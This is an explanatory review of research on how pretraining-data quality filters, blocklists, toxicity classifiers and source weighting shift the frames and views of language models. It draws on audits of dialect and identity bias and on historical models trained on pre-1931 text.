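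When a developer keeps its corpus secret, outsiders can't count its documents, search them, or calculate their influence. Releasing the model's parameters doesn't solve this; Xu and colleagues still had to pair Llama 3 with a substitute corpus. Outsiders can still test the model for memorised text, question it, and draw comparisons with open corpora. The close agreement that Ceron and colleagues found makes open corpora a reasonable guide to the ordinary web pages in a secret one, but not to licensed news archives, text the developer generated with other models, or the weight it gives each source. Laws that require developers to summarise their data sources help only a little, because nobody can search a summary for the documents behind an answer.

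## What do quality filters keep and what do they remove?

Developers discard most of what crawlers collect. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran several common filters on a random sample of Common Crawl. Selecting English pages left 28.2% of the tokens. The rules behind RefinedWeb, which include a language check, left 13%. The recipe for DCLM-Baseline, an open corpus with much stricter selection, left 2.1%.

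Developers don't design quality filters to choose between viewpoints, except for a few that target propaganda or text about AI. A filter can still change the balance between two sides of a dispute if one side's writing tends to score higher.

### How the filters work

The simplest filter is a word blocklist. The C4 dataset excludes every page that contains any word on a list of mostly sexual and obscene terms. The rule ignores context, so it can remove sex education pages as well as pornography.

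Heuristics are rules about features that a program can count, such as Olmo 3's limits on length, repetition and symbols. Another rule, which DeepMind used for its Gopher model, requires a page to contain at least two occurrences of common words such as "the", "of" and "with". Heuristics take little compute and remove a lot of menus, code and spam.

Many developers then choose a reference set of documents they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, and train a classifier to distinguish these from random web pages by their words. The classifier's score for a new page is the estimated probability that the page came from the reference set. Developers keep the top-scoring pages, or sample pages with a probability that depends on the score, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. For a perplexity filter, developers instead train a small language model on the reference set and keep the pages whose words this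 model predicts well.

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled as toxic or harmless. The best-known one, Perspective API, comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It scores text from 0 to 1, and developers drop text above some cutoff.

The newest quality filters imitate a large language model's ratings. For the corpus FineWeb-Edu, Llama 3 70B rated a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding points as a page met more criteria. Running such a large model on billions of pages would cost too much, so the developers trained a model of 110 million parameters to reproduce its ratings and used the smaller model to score the whole collection. Pages that score below 3 are usually removed.

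### How unequal pass rates change a corpus

Suppose the web holds 10,000 pages that present the clearing of the central square as a return to order and 10,000 that present it as repression. Newspapers and official bodies wrote most of the first group, and participants wrote most of the second on their own sites. A filter that favours professional prose keeps 12% of the first group and 6% of the second. The corpus then contains twice as many pages with the public-order frame (1,200) as with the repression frame (600), even though nobody selected pages by viewpoint.

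According to the source formula, the model would use the public-order frame in 67% of its answers instead of 50%, and even more often at a low temperature.

A small difference in style is enough to produce these pass rates. If each group's scores form a bell curve with the same spread, pass rates of 12% and 6% mean that the averages differ by only 0.38 standard deviations. The same gap produces a larger ratio between the pass rates when the cutoff is stricter. If half of the public-order pages pass, 35% of the others do too, a ratio of 1.4:1. If only 2% of the public-order pages pass, which is about as strict as DCLM-Baseline, 0.75% of the others do, a ratio of 2.7:1.

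A filter's effect on the balance between two sides depends only on the ratio of their pass rates. If a blocklist removes 4% of one side's pages and 2% of the other's, the first side loses pages at twice the rate, but the balance hardly changes because 96% and 98% of the pages remain.

### Which writing scores well

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, the first detailed audit of this kind. Their reference set consisted of Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. BBC and *Guardian* articles were the most common of those web pages. They then scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools with the rebuilt filter, which let them match the writing to census data about each school's area.

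School newspapers from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. A doubling of local home values, or a 14-point increase in the urban share of the population, was associated with an average score one percentage point higher. All the factors together explained 14% of the variation in scores between schools. Scores were also higher in counties that voted Democratic, but those counties tend to be more urban and educated, so this correlation doesn't show that the filter favoured their politics.

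Subject and style affected scores more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by about 5 points. This would lower the scores of participants' first-person accounts of the protest.

The filter also failed to separate reliable from unreliable news. Gururangan and colleagues scored 9,900 articles from outlets that fact-checkers rated highly and 7,700 from outlets they rated poorly, and found no significant difference in the scores. A misleading story in a professional news style should therefore pass about as easily as an accurate one.

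In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to 10.3 million websites whose owners had written a page about themselves. For each site, they took the owner's interests, occupation and location from that page and ran ten quality and language filters on another page. Under the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, 27% of pages from news and media sites scored in the top tenth, as did 38% of pages from people who called themselves correspondents. A third of home inspectors' pages scored in the bottom tenth, as did 16% of pages from a group of personal blogs.

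Results depended heavily on the choice of filter. A classifier trained on Wikipedia alone favoured research, film and music over news. A perplexity filter also based on Wikipedia ranked the topics quite differently (the correlation was only 0.38). Language detectors tended to give low scores to English pages from Asia, partly because they often included names or passages in other languages. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe. But some expected biases did not appear. Most filters removed organisations' pages more often than individuals' pages, and Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's scores and its GDP.

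These audits compare different authors writing about different things. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, came closer to isolating style. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The mean FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. At the usual cutoff of 3, about 6% of the rewritten documents passed even though their originals had scored 2 or lower. The mean score rose in all 26 subject areas tested.

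Some of that increase may be deserved, since a rewrite can make a messy page clearer and nobody checked every document for added or lost information. But the small classifier probably isn't the only source of the problem. When people in the study applied the original scoring instructions to 100 documents, mostly ones where rewriting had made a large difference, their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of the large model that supplies the training labels.

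The rewriting test is the most relevant of these results for frames. Official bodies can easily publish in an encyclopedic style, which witnesses usually don't use. Rewriting a witness's account in that style would also tend to remove the moral language that conveys part of its frame.

### Why the reference set doesn't settle the outcome

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that filtering web text with a classifier trained on a reference set, such as Wikipedia, does not reliably make the text more like that set. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web text filtered to different degrees, using several reference sets. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to science questions. If it had also made the text more like the reference set, the models should have become better at predicting that set. With most reference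 sets, their predictions improved at first but got worse as filtering became stricter, and some models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference set less well than a model trained on the unfiltered text.

The explanation lies in what the classifier calculates. An ideal classifier gives document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the document's probability in the reference set and p_web(x) its probability in the unfiltered web text. Ranking by this score is the same as ranking by the ratio p_ref(x) / p_web(x), so a document does well if it is common in the reference set or rare on the web.

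Suppose a plain style makes up 10% of both the reference set and the web. The ratio of its reference share to its web share is 1, so its score is 0.5. A citation-heavy style makes up 2% of the reference set but only 0.1% of the web, so its ratio is 20 and its score is 0.95. The filter would keep the citation-heavy pages first, although the plain style is five times as common in the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that these filters help mainly by discarding text that looks like the worst of the web.

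A developer therefore can't make a corpus balanced just by choosing a balanced reference set. If the reference set uses two frames equally often but 80% of web pages on the subject use the first, the ratio of reference share to web share is 0.625 for the first frame and 2.5 for the second. An ideal classifier would favour the rarer frame and partly correct the imbalance. A real classifier relies on vocabulary and style across all subjects at once, so it could instead make the imbalance worse. A developer can only find out by comparing the text before and after filtering.

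### Dialects and identities

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examines how often pretraining data includes African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak. Software that estimates dialect from word use identified it in 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, about 0.03% in FineWeb, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which is FineWeb after educational filtering. Deas and colleagues also used 16 filters to score equal numbers of texts in African American Language and mainstream White English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the texts in African American Language.

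C4 exists in versions with and without blocklist filtering, so the blocklist's effect is easy to calculate. The blocklist removed 37% of the texts identified as African American Language, compared with less than 8% of all texts.

However, the dialect software made many mistakes. Three native speakers checked more than 1,000 of the texts it had selected from C4 and found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Accuracy was lowest for texts with an estimated probability of 0.9 or more, of which the speakers confirmed only 23%. The test of the 16 filters used texts with a probability of at least 0.8, so part of the difference may come from the removal of search spam. The native speakers also judged that the blocklist had removed many texts unsuitable for a model to imitate, as its makers intended.

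Different kinds of filters can have opposite effects on the same group. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) found the names of well-known people in Common Crawl pages and counted how many mentions each of seven filters removed. The blocklist used for C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality classifier trained on Reddit-linked pages removed 33.1% of mentions of the women and 44.6% of mentions of the men. The blocklist therefore lowered the ratio of women's mentions to men's by 2%, while the classifier raised it by 21%. The classifier, which was not designed to remove harmful content, had a much larger effect on who appears in the corpus. It was also poor at removing such content, keeping 69% of the sentences that the blocklists and toxicity classifiers had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences.

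*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, reported much larger differences between groups. Among sentences that at least one of the audit's four filters had flagged, the C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 99.3% of those mentioning Central America, while the HateBERT classifier flagged 0.4%. Because the percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't show how likely an ordinary sentence about Central America is to be removed.

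Two linguistics students also reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the percentage doesn't apply to filtering in general. The review also offers rare evidence of how these tools treat political framing. All four pretraining filters passed a sentence that accused the Democratic party of using asylum as a guise for bringing in foreign voters. All three guardrails, which are models that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs during use, classified it as unsafe. Toxicity filters mostly respond to particular words, so they can miss a hostile frame expressed in polite language.

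A further problem is that developers use Perspective API both to filter training data and to evaluate language models. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers about the tool or based on it. Researchers used it to filter training data in 29 of them and to evaluate language models in 61. Earlier tests had shown that the tool gives high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in African American English and to statements such as "I am a gay man". If a developer removes such sentences from the corpus and the resulting model rarely writes anything like them, the model gets a good safety score from the same tool, and the evaluation can't reveal that the filter removed harmless text.

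Jigsaw also changed the model behind the tool without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of models on one benchmark changed. The same cutoff may therefore have removed quite different text from two corpora filtered in different years. Jigsaw plans to shut the service down at the end of 2026, after which nobody will be able to repeat the filtering.

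### What filtering achieves

Developers filter training data because it usually produces better models for the same amount of computing. Nait Saada and colleagues found this on science questions, except that using a reference set of mathematical web pages helped only until the selection became too narrow. Ziems and colleagues note that DCLM's developers chose their classifier because it raised scores on general benchmarks. Filtering can also help in languages other than English. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), a Llama 2 model trained further on educational Romanian text did better than the same model trained further on an equal amount of unfiltered text.

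An unfiltered web corpus wouldn't be neutral either, because its balance would depend on who publishes the most pages, including advertisers and automated spam sites. Removal also doesn't always harm an author. Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would rather not have their work in a training corpus.

The case for filtering is weaker when computing power is plentiful. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on a pool of 670 million tokens and on five filtered versions of it, repeating the data many times. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered pool when trained for long enough. This was true even though the test texts came from C4, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of AI-written textbooks and articles, all much cleaner than the raw web. Large models even improved when web pages with their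 words in random order were added.

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 8,000 times the number needed to train a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens. Filtering therefore helps for now, but developers with more computing power have a reason to loosen their filters. Doing so would also reduce the effect of any difference in how the filters score different viewpoints.

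### Does a skewed filter produce a skewed model?

The audits of school newspapers, personal websites, dialect and identity cover only the corpus, not models trained on it. To infer a model's default frame from their results, one has to assume that the skew in what filters keep changes the balance of views within a subject, and that the model learns the changed balance.

The first assumption is doubtful for much of what the audits found. In *AboutMe*, a page's topic generally affected its quality score more than its author's location or whether the author was an individual or an organisation. If a filter keeps more pages about politics and fewer about home repair, the training data contains more political text, but each side's share of that text can stay the same. Under the source formula, the default frame on a political question then stays the same too. Olmo 3's data pipeline ranked pages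 by quality within each topic, which removes most of this skew. It leaves differences in style between authors on the same topic, which are the ones that could favour one frame. The rewriting test shows that such differences affect scores, but none of these audits measured whether the two sides of a real dispute pass the filters at different rates.

The experiments that did train models provide little direct evidence on the second assumption, because they mostly did not measure stance or framing. Nait Saada and colleagues measured accuracy and prediction error, Mohri and colleagues mainly prediction error, and the Romanian study benchmark performance. The nearest evidence concerns knowledge and performance. *FineVision* (2025) describes an earlier study of models that learn from images and captions. Keeping only English captions raised their scores on benchmarks centred on Western countries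 but made them worse at understanding other cultures and at handling images from poorer households. So a filter can shift what a model knows in the same direction as it shifts the data, and this can raise scores on the usual benchmarks. Similarly, Stranisci and colleagues cite research in which filtering out text with identity terms made language models perform worse for the groups concerned.

The corpora that Ceron and colleagues compared leaned the same way politically despite their different filters, which is also some evidence against filtering having large political effects. It is weak evidence about topics such as a foreign dispute or a local protest, where the balance of views may depend on a few hundred pages.

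Researchers could test this directly by sorting web pages on several disputes by frame and recording how many pages with each frame pass a filter. They could then train one model on the filtered text and another on an equal amount of unfiltered text, and compare the probabilities each model assigns to pairs of sentences that differ only in frame. Both training sets would need the same number of pages on each dispute. Otherwise, a difference between the models could come from the amount of text on a dispute rather than the balance of frames.

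## How far does changing the mix of sources change the model's outlook?

After filtering, developers choose how often each remaining document appears in training. They usually make this choice for whole sources, such as Wikipedia, scientific papers or general web pages. Most published work on this choice measures its effect on the model's performance. The evidence about outlook comes mainly from more drastic changes, in which researchers continued a model's training on partisan news or trained one from scratch on old books and newspapers.

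### Natural shares and training shares

A source's natural share is its fraction of all available tokens. Its source weight also depends on repetition. If nₛ is the number of tokens available from source s, and rₛ is the average number of times the model reads each of them, then

weight of s = nₛrₛ / Σₜ nₜrₜ

where the sum runs over all sources. Upsampling a source means giving it a higher r than the rest.

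OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, is a useful historical example because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports how much each source contributed to its training mix.

| Source | Available tokens (billions) | Natural share | Share of training | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered Common Crawl | 410 | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 19 | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
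| First book collection | 12 | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Second book collection | 55 | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

The model's training used a typical Wikipedia sentence about eight times as often as a typical Common Crawl sentence, and left out more than half of the Common Crawl text.

An invented example shows how much such weights could matter. Suppose we count only two sources. Common Crawl pages use frame B in half of their text about a dispute, the other source always uses it, and both devote the same share of their text to the dispute. GPT-3's weights would raise frame B's share of the text about the dispute from 50.4% to 52.4% if the other source is Wikipedia, and from 52% to 63% if it is the Reddit-linked pages. Wikipedia was too small for a fivefold increase to make much difference, except on subjects that few web pages discuss. The same arithmetic applies to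 any encyclopedia a developer might use instead, including the AI-written Grokipedia, which researchers have compared with Wikipedia as training text.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that training on the same text up to about four times lowered a model's prediction error almost as much as new text would have, but further repetition helped less and less. They didn't measure stance or framing, so we don't know whether a frame's influence levels off at the same point.

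Developers can also change a source's influence by moving it to the end of training. In this stage they gradually reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each batch of text moves the parameters, and they often save their most carefully chosen text for it. Little training follows that could undo what the model learns from this text. A source's share of the whole corpus can therefore understate its influence if it appears late. For example, a source that made up 1% of Olmo 3's midtraining data and appeared nowhere else would supply less than 0.02% of all the tokens. Some researchers have used this stage to add text about how AI systems behave.

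### Automatic mixing

GPT-3's developers set their weights by judgement. More recent methods search for the best weights, and the result depends on what "best" means.

In *DoReMi* (2023), Xie, Pham and colleagues trained a small reference model on an initial mix. They then trained a second small model and, as it learned, raised the weights of the sources on which its prediction error most exceeded the reference model's. They used the average weights from that run as the mix for a much larger model. On the Pile, this raised the weight of Common Crawl text from about 11% to about 61%. *RegMix* (2024) resembles the method described earlier for Olmo 3, in which many tiny models are trained on different mixes. It picks the mix predicted to give the lowest error on text, whereas Olmo 3's developers used scores on test tasks.

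None of these objectives refers to viewpoint. As with filters, the default frame depends on the balance within a subject. Using more blogs and fewer newspapers could change that balance a good deal, and the developer would not learn this from the procedure, because models trained on either mix might predict the next token equally well. *DoReMi* and *RegMix* report prediction error and benchmark scores, so the size of this side effect in practice is unknown.

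### Source labels and preferred outlets

A model normally has to infer where a document came from, but developers can provide this information by putting the document's web address before the text. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) included addresses during the first 90% of training and left them out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way performed as well as one trained normally, while using a third less data. Putting Wikipedia's address before a prompt also reduced harmful output.

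In the source formula, an address in the prompt makes P(s | prompt) much larger for one source than for the others. In the earlier example, state-aligned outlets use frame A 90% of the time and other outlets use it 20% of the time. Adding an outlet's address to the prompt should move the chance of frame A towards that outlet's own rate. Without an address, the chance should stay near the 70% that the mix implies. Labels would therefore make it easier to request a particular source's frame, but they wouldn't remove the default. Gao and colleagues did not test this on contested subjects.

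Models also learn associations with outlets from ordinary text that mentions them. Khan and colleagues, whose experiment with identical news stories was described earlier, found that these associations depend on familiar wording. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when it was identified by name, but only 53% when it was identified by its handle on X. Larger models generally had stronger preferences.

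Models' preferences for particular outlets matter when an assistant selects articles for a user. In a test with real stories from AllSides, a site that collects left, centre and right coverage of the same events, the outlet's name influenced the models' choices more than the content did. Telling the models to ignore the source mostly failed. Earlier studies had found that models recommend left-leaning news, and Khan and colleagues report that these preferences help explain why. An assistant can pass on an outlet's frame without adopting it, by choosing that outlet's article.

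It is less clear whether the preferences come from the pretraining mix. Models from different companies produce similar rankings, which suggests that the preferences come from web text they were all trained on. But two assistants built on the same Llama base model, one by Meta and the other trained on the output of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, had markedly different preferences. At least that difference must come from post-training.

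### More training on partisan text

The best-known early experiment on outlook is now mostly of historical interest, because it used two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) collected six sets of text of roughly equal size, with left, centre and right sets from news outlets and the same three from Reddit. They removed posts that a classifier labelled hateful, to test the effect of respectable but slanted text. Then they continued the pretraining of both models on each set separately.

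The researchers measured stance with the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social score and an economic score, each from −10 to +10. GPT-2 wrote responses, which a classifier marked as agreement or disagreement. RoBERTa predicts missing words, so they had it fill the gap in "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "disagree".

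Training generally moved the models toward the political leaning of the text. The largest reported change was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most changes were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and its economic score by 0.61, while news moved them by 0.64 and 0.90. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because Reddit arguments are often about social issues, while newspapers report more on the economy. Training for longer, or on more partisan text, did not push RoBERTa to either extreme.

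The more surprising results came from a second stage, in which the team fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions on the same labelled examples to detect either hate speech or false political claims. Differences in performance would suggest that the partisan text had affected more than the models' questionnaire answers. Averaged over true and false items, the original scored 88.8% at detecting false claims, the left-leaning versions 88.6% and 87.8%, and the right-leaning versions 86.5% and 86.0%.

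The versions also made different mistakes. Left-leaning versions were stricter with false claims from right-leaning media and more lenient with those from outlets such as CNN and the *New York Times*, and right-leaning versions did the reverse. In detecting hate speech against Black people, the left-leaning versions scored about 90 and the right-leaning ones 88 to 89. The right-leaning versions' advantage on hate speech against dominant groups was less consistent. Both did better than the left-leaning versions when the target was white people, but the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst of the four when the target was men. Combining all four versions' answers raised the score on false claims to 90.9%, more than any version achieved alone, as one would expect if their errors differed.

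These gaps are small, but they show that a change in the training text can affect judgements on a task that doesn't involve giving an opinion. They also remained after fine-tuning on identical examples. The experiment can't show how a source's weight in an ordinary corpus affects a large model, because the partisan text came at the end of training and wasn't mixed with other text.

Feng and colleagues also noticed that BERT-related models, many of which had trained heavily on books, gave more socially conservative responses than the GPT models, which had trained mostly on web text. They suggested that older books were part of the reason. This is only a hypothesis, because the two families differ in many other ways, but later researchers have tested the effect of old text much more directly.

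### Talkie and its twin

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) replaced the whole corpus in *Introducing talkie*. They trained Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a corpus of recent web pages, using the same design and amount of computing. In principle, any systematic difference between the two models comes from the text.

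So far, Levine and colleagues have used the twin to compare abilities. Talkie did worse than the twin on average in standard tests, and removing questions about things unknown in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The announcement warns that Talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and can offend. This is plausible, but the announcement reports no measurement of those values.

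*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of period writing, comes closer to testing outlook. Its 866 questions are based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930 and specify the kind of author whose answer is wanted. One question asks how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu might have answered in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's memorandum. A wrong option, from a British commission's 1882 report, credits Macaulay's advocacy. Both passages can be factually accurate, but they give different causes, so this question tests something close to a frame.

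The benchmark scores Talkie's base model and the twin on whether they give the authentic answer a higher probability per token than several wrong ones. On questions of this kind, Talkie succeeded 24.9% of the time and the twin, which has the same design, 13.6%. Most questions have three to seven wrong options, so random guessing would succeed roughly an eighth to a quarter of the time. Underwood and colleagues point out that modern models can fall below chance here because they give modern phrasing a higher probability. The twin may therefore have failed on style rather than viewpoint, and Talkie's score doesn't show much grasp of who would have held which view.

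### What Talkie says about right and wrong

The most direct measurement of moral views compares Talkie with a different model, GPT-5.5. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences about subjects such as contraception, the death penalty, and a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her. They had both models complete each sentence at least 25 times with a one-word judgement and a reason, then recorded each model's most common position.

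The two models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve. Talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences disturb the harmony of a marriage. It also called hitting a misbehaving child justifiable, on the grounds that this prevents worse behaviour. These answers include a cause as well as a verdict, so they contain more of a frame than agreement with a statement would. However, the comparison between the models counted only the verdicts.

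Yakura and colleagues chose the twelve questions from about 420 candidates partly because they were morally contested, so ten out of twelve doesn't measure how far 1930 is from today. They say that the result doesn't apply to moral topics in general. GPT-5.5 is also more capable than the model it was compared with, and its post-training was quite different. It declined to take a position in 94 of 300 initial attempts, so the researchers made it choose a side. Its default on those questions was to avoid a verdict, probably because of its post-training. A comparison with the twin would remove many of these differences, as Yakura and colleagues suggest.

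Their main experiment measured the beliefs of people who used the models. After participants talked with Talkie and tried to predict its judgements, their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 out of 7. With GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. A model's outlook can evidently affect what its users think about the past, whether or not the model represents the past correctly.

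### Other historical models

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters, on text that stops at 1913. They made about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's libraries. Parliamentary debates make up 0.36% and London court proceedings 0.07%, although these are some of the few sources that record speech. The team did not test other mixes of sources. They measured the model's general ability and knowledge of historical events, and they call the model "one possible 1913 worldview" as a caution, not as a finding about its values.

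Luo and colleagues also mention Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs ranging from 1913 to 1946. Such a family could support a better test than any single model, because researchers could ask every version the same moral questions and see whether the answers change as later text is added and the design stays the same.

*Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind on Chinese, though it measured familiarity with events rather than values. Liu trained Lüshi-1840, a model with just under a billion parameters, on 12,262 books selected as older than 1840. Liu set the source weights by hand, repeating the oldest texts up to two and a half times and halving the weight of the Buddhist and Daoist canons. To test the effect of adding a source, Liu then trained two smaller models, one on the same text as Lüshi-1840 and the other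 on that text plus 2.7% more, mainly court records from 1821 onwards and books from after 1840.

Liu tested both models on year-by-year histories that neither had trained on. For events from the 1360s to the 1810s, the text was almost equally predictable for both, with a difference within 2% in every decade. From the 1820s, when the added records begin, the text was 7% harder to predict for the model without them, and from the 1840s on it was 10% to 20% harder. A second training run of the model without the records gave results close to the first, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

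This is the clearest controlled result on source mixing among the historical models, and it fits the source formula. The added text was a tiny part of the corpus but a large part of its material on those decades, and the effect was almost entirely limited to them. The result doesn't show that frames change in the same way, because Liu's test responds to names, events and the conventions of court prose, and a model can become familiar with all of these without adopting the court's judgements.

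### Fiction by the decade

In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) did measure social attitudes, but in fine-tuned models. For each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, they fine-tuned a separate copy of three modern assistants, including Llama 3 70B, on that decade's bestselling novels. The copies still contain what the original assistants learned from modern text. The team gave the copies sentences to complete, such as one about the chief executive of a company, and recorded which social group appeared in the answer. This test measures associations, not stances or frames.

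The 1950s version of Llama made the chief executive a woman in 8% of its answers and the 2010s version in 22%. References to same-sex relationships rose from 2% to 12% in sentences about a woman's fiancé. But some answers became less inclusive. The share describing a mathematician as Black fell from 28% to 6%, and the share associating Islam with defacing a monument rose from 22% to 48%.

Each figure is based on 50 answers, so 8% is four answers and 22% is eleven. The study links a rise in the Islam figure from 26% to 38% in the 2000s to the aftermath of the September 11 attacks, but chance could easily produce a difference of six answers, and the figure had already been 34% in the 1960s and 36% in the 1980s. A further problem with the chief executive result is that Madhusudan and colleagues found no use of the term "CEO" in the 1950s novels. The model must have generalised from other characters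 in authority or drawn on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

There is better evidence that the books influenced the answers in some way. After fine-tuning, the three assistants gave similar answers to several prompts despite their different designs. For example, they made a nurse a woman in about 70% of cases. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that book content is the main cause. They may be right, but the three assistants probably also shared much of their web text, and associations like this one are common in both books and web text.

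### How later influences get in

These results all depend on the text really being old, which is hard to ensure. Talkie's 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, although its developers tried to filter out such material. Luo and colleagues traced two TypewriterLM answers containing later information, one about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had catalogued under the year of their first issue. In Liu's first Chinese corpus, a program assigned a writer who died in 1929 to the sixth century because it mistook the surname Liang for the Liang dynasty. After extensive cleaning, one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by an editor from 1924.

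Leaked facts are recognisable, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that leaked social values are hard to detect. A modern editor's introduction, for example, can contribute a judgement about slavery or empire without mentioning any later event. Liu's tests of the finished model did not detect even the contamination Liu had already found in the corpus. Leaked values would usually make a historical model seem more modern than its period.

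Scanning errors also distort the mix. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Transcription software makes the most errors on complicated layouts and poor scans, so crowded newspaper pages should contain more errors than well-printed books. If so, newspapers, and any outlook more common in them than in books, influence the model less than newspapers' share of tokens suggests.

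Post-training then introduces modern influences. Talkie's developers first trained it to converse using old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge which of its answers followed instructions better, and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this affects its behaviour. After this process, an earlier, smaller version wrote in numbered lists like a modern website. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, limiting its example answers to words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words. Even so, modern models wrote some of the questions and helped select which examples to keep.

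Even a perfectly clean model would learn from what people published and libraries preserved, which is not the same as what people believed. Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's verdicts on eight of their questions with the oldest available Gallup polls, and Talkie agreed with the majority on five. Coin tosses would do at least that well more than a third of the time. The polls also date from 1936 to 1969, so they are not a fair test of opinion in 1930. The comparison is therefore not good evidence that Talkie reflects the public opinion of its time. Its developers' corpus gives little reason to expect that it would, since most people never wrote a book, a patent or a court opinion.

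### Asking a modern model to sound old

If a modern corpus contains a lot of old text, a prompt might be enough to bring out a period's outlook. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tried this with GPT-4o in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave the model passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. A classifier then estimated a date for each continuation.

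Most of GPT-4o's continuations looked like text from the twenty-first century, and twenty example passages worked no better than one. A much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the real passages closely, although its writing was less coherent. Fine-tuning GPT-4o mini on about two thousand passages also produced a close match in estimated date. Human experts were harder to fool in a separate test, where they saw one authentic answer to a question beside three from modern models. They picked the authentic answer 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. The questions covered subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, a disease that many then blamed on a fungus.

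The source formula suggests why prompting falls short. A request for a view from 1910 resembles modern writing about 1910 at least as much as it resembles writing from that year. History books, costume dramas and school essays emphasize what seems strange about the period today. A model trained on them could describe 1910 as later generations see it.

Newer models are much better at the task. In the *Chronologic* benchmark, the style of GPT-6 Astra's answers was typically within about four years of the target date. On the questions that required a passage suited to a particular author or setting, it scored 71.4, compared with 32.9 for Talkie's conversational version and about 90 for authentic answers. The description of the setting clearly helped, since GPT-5.4's score on these questions fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when Underwood and colleagues gave it the wrong settings.

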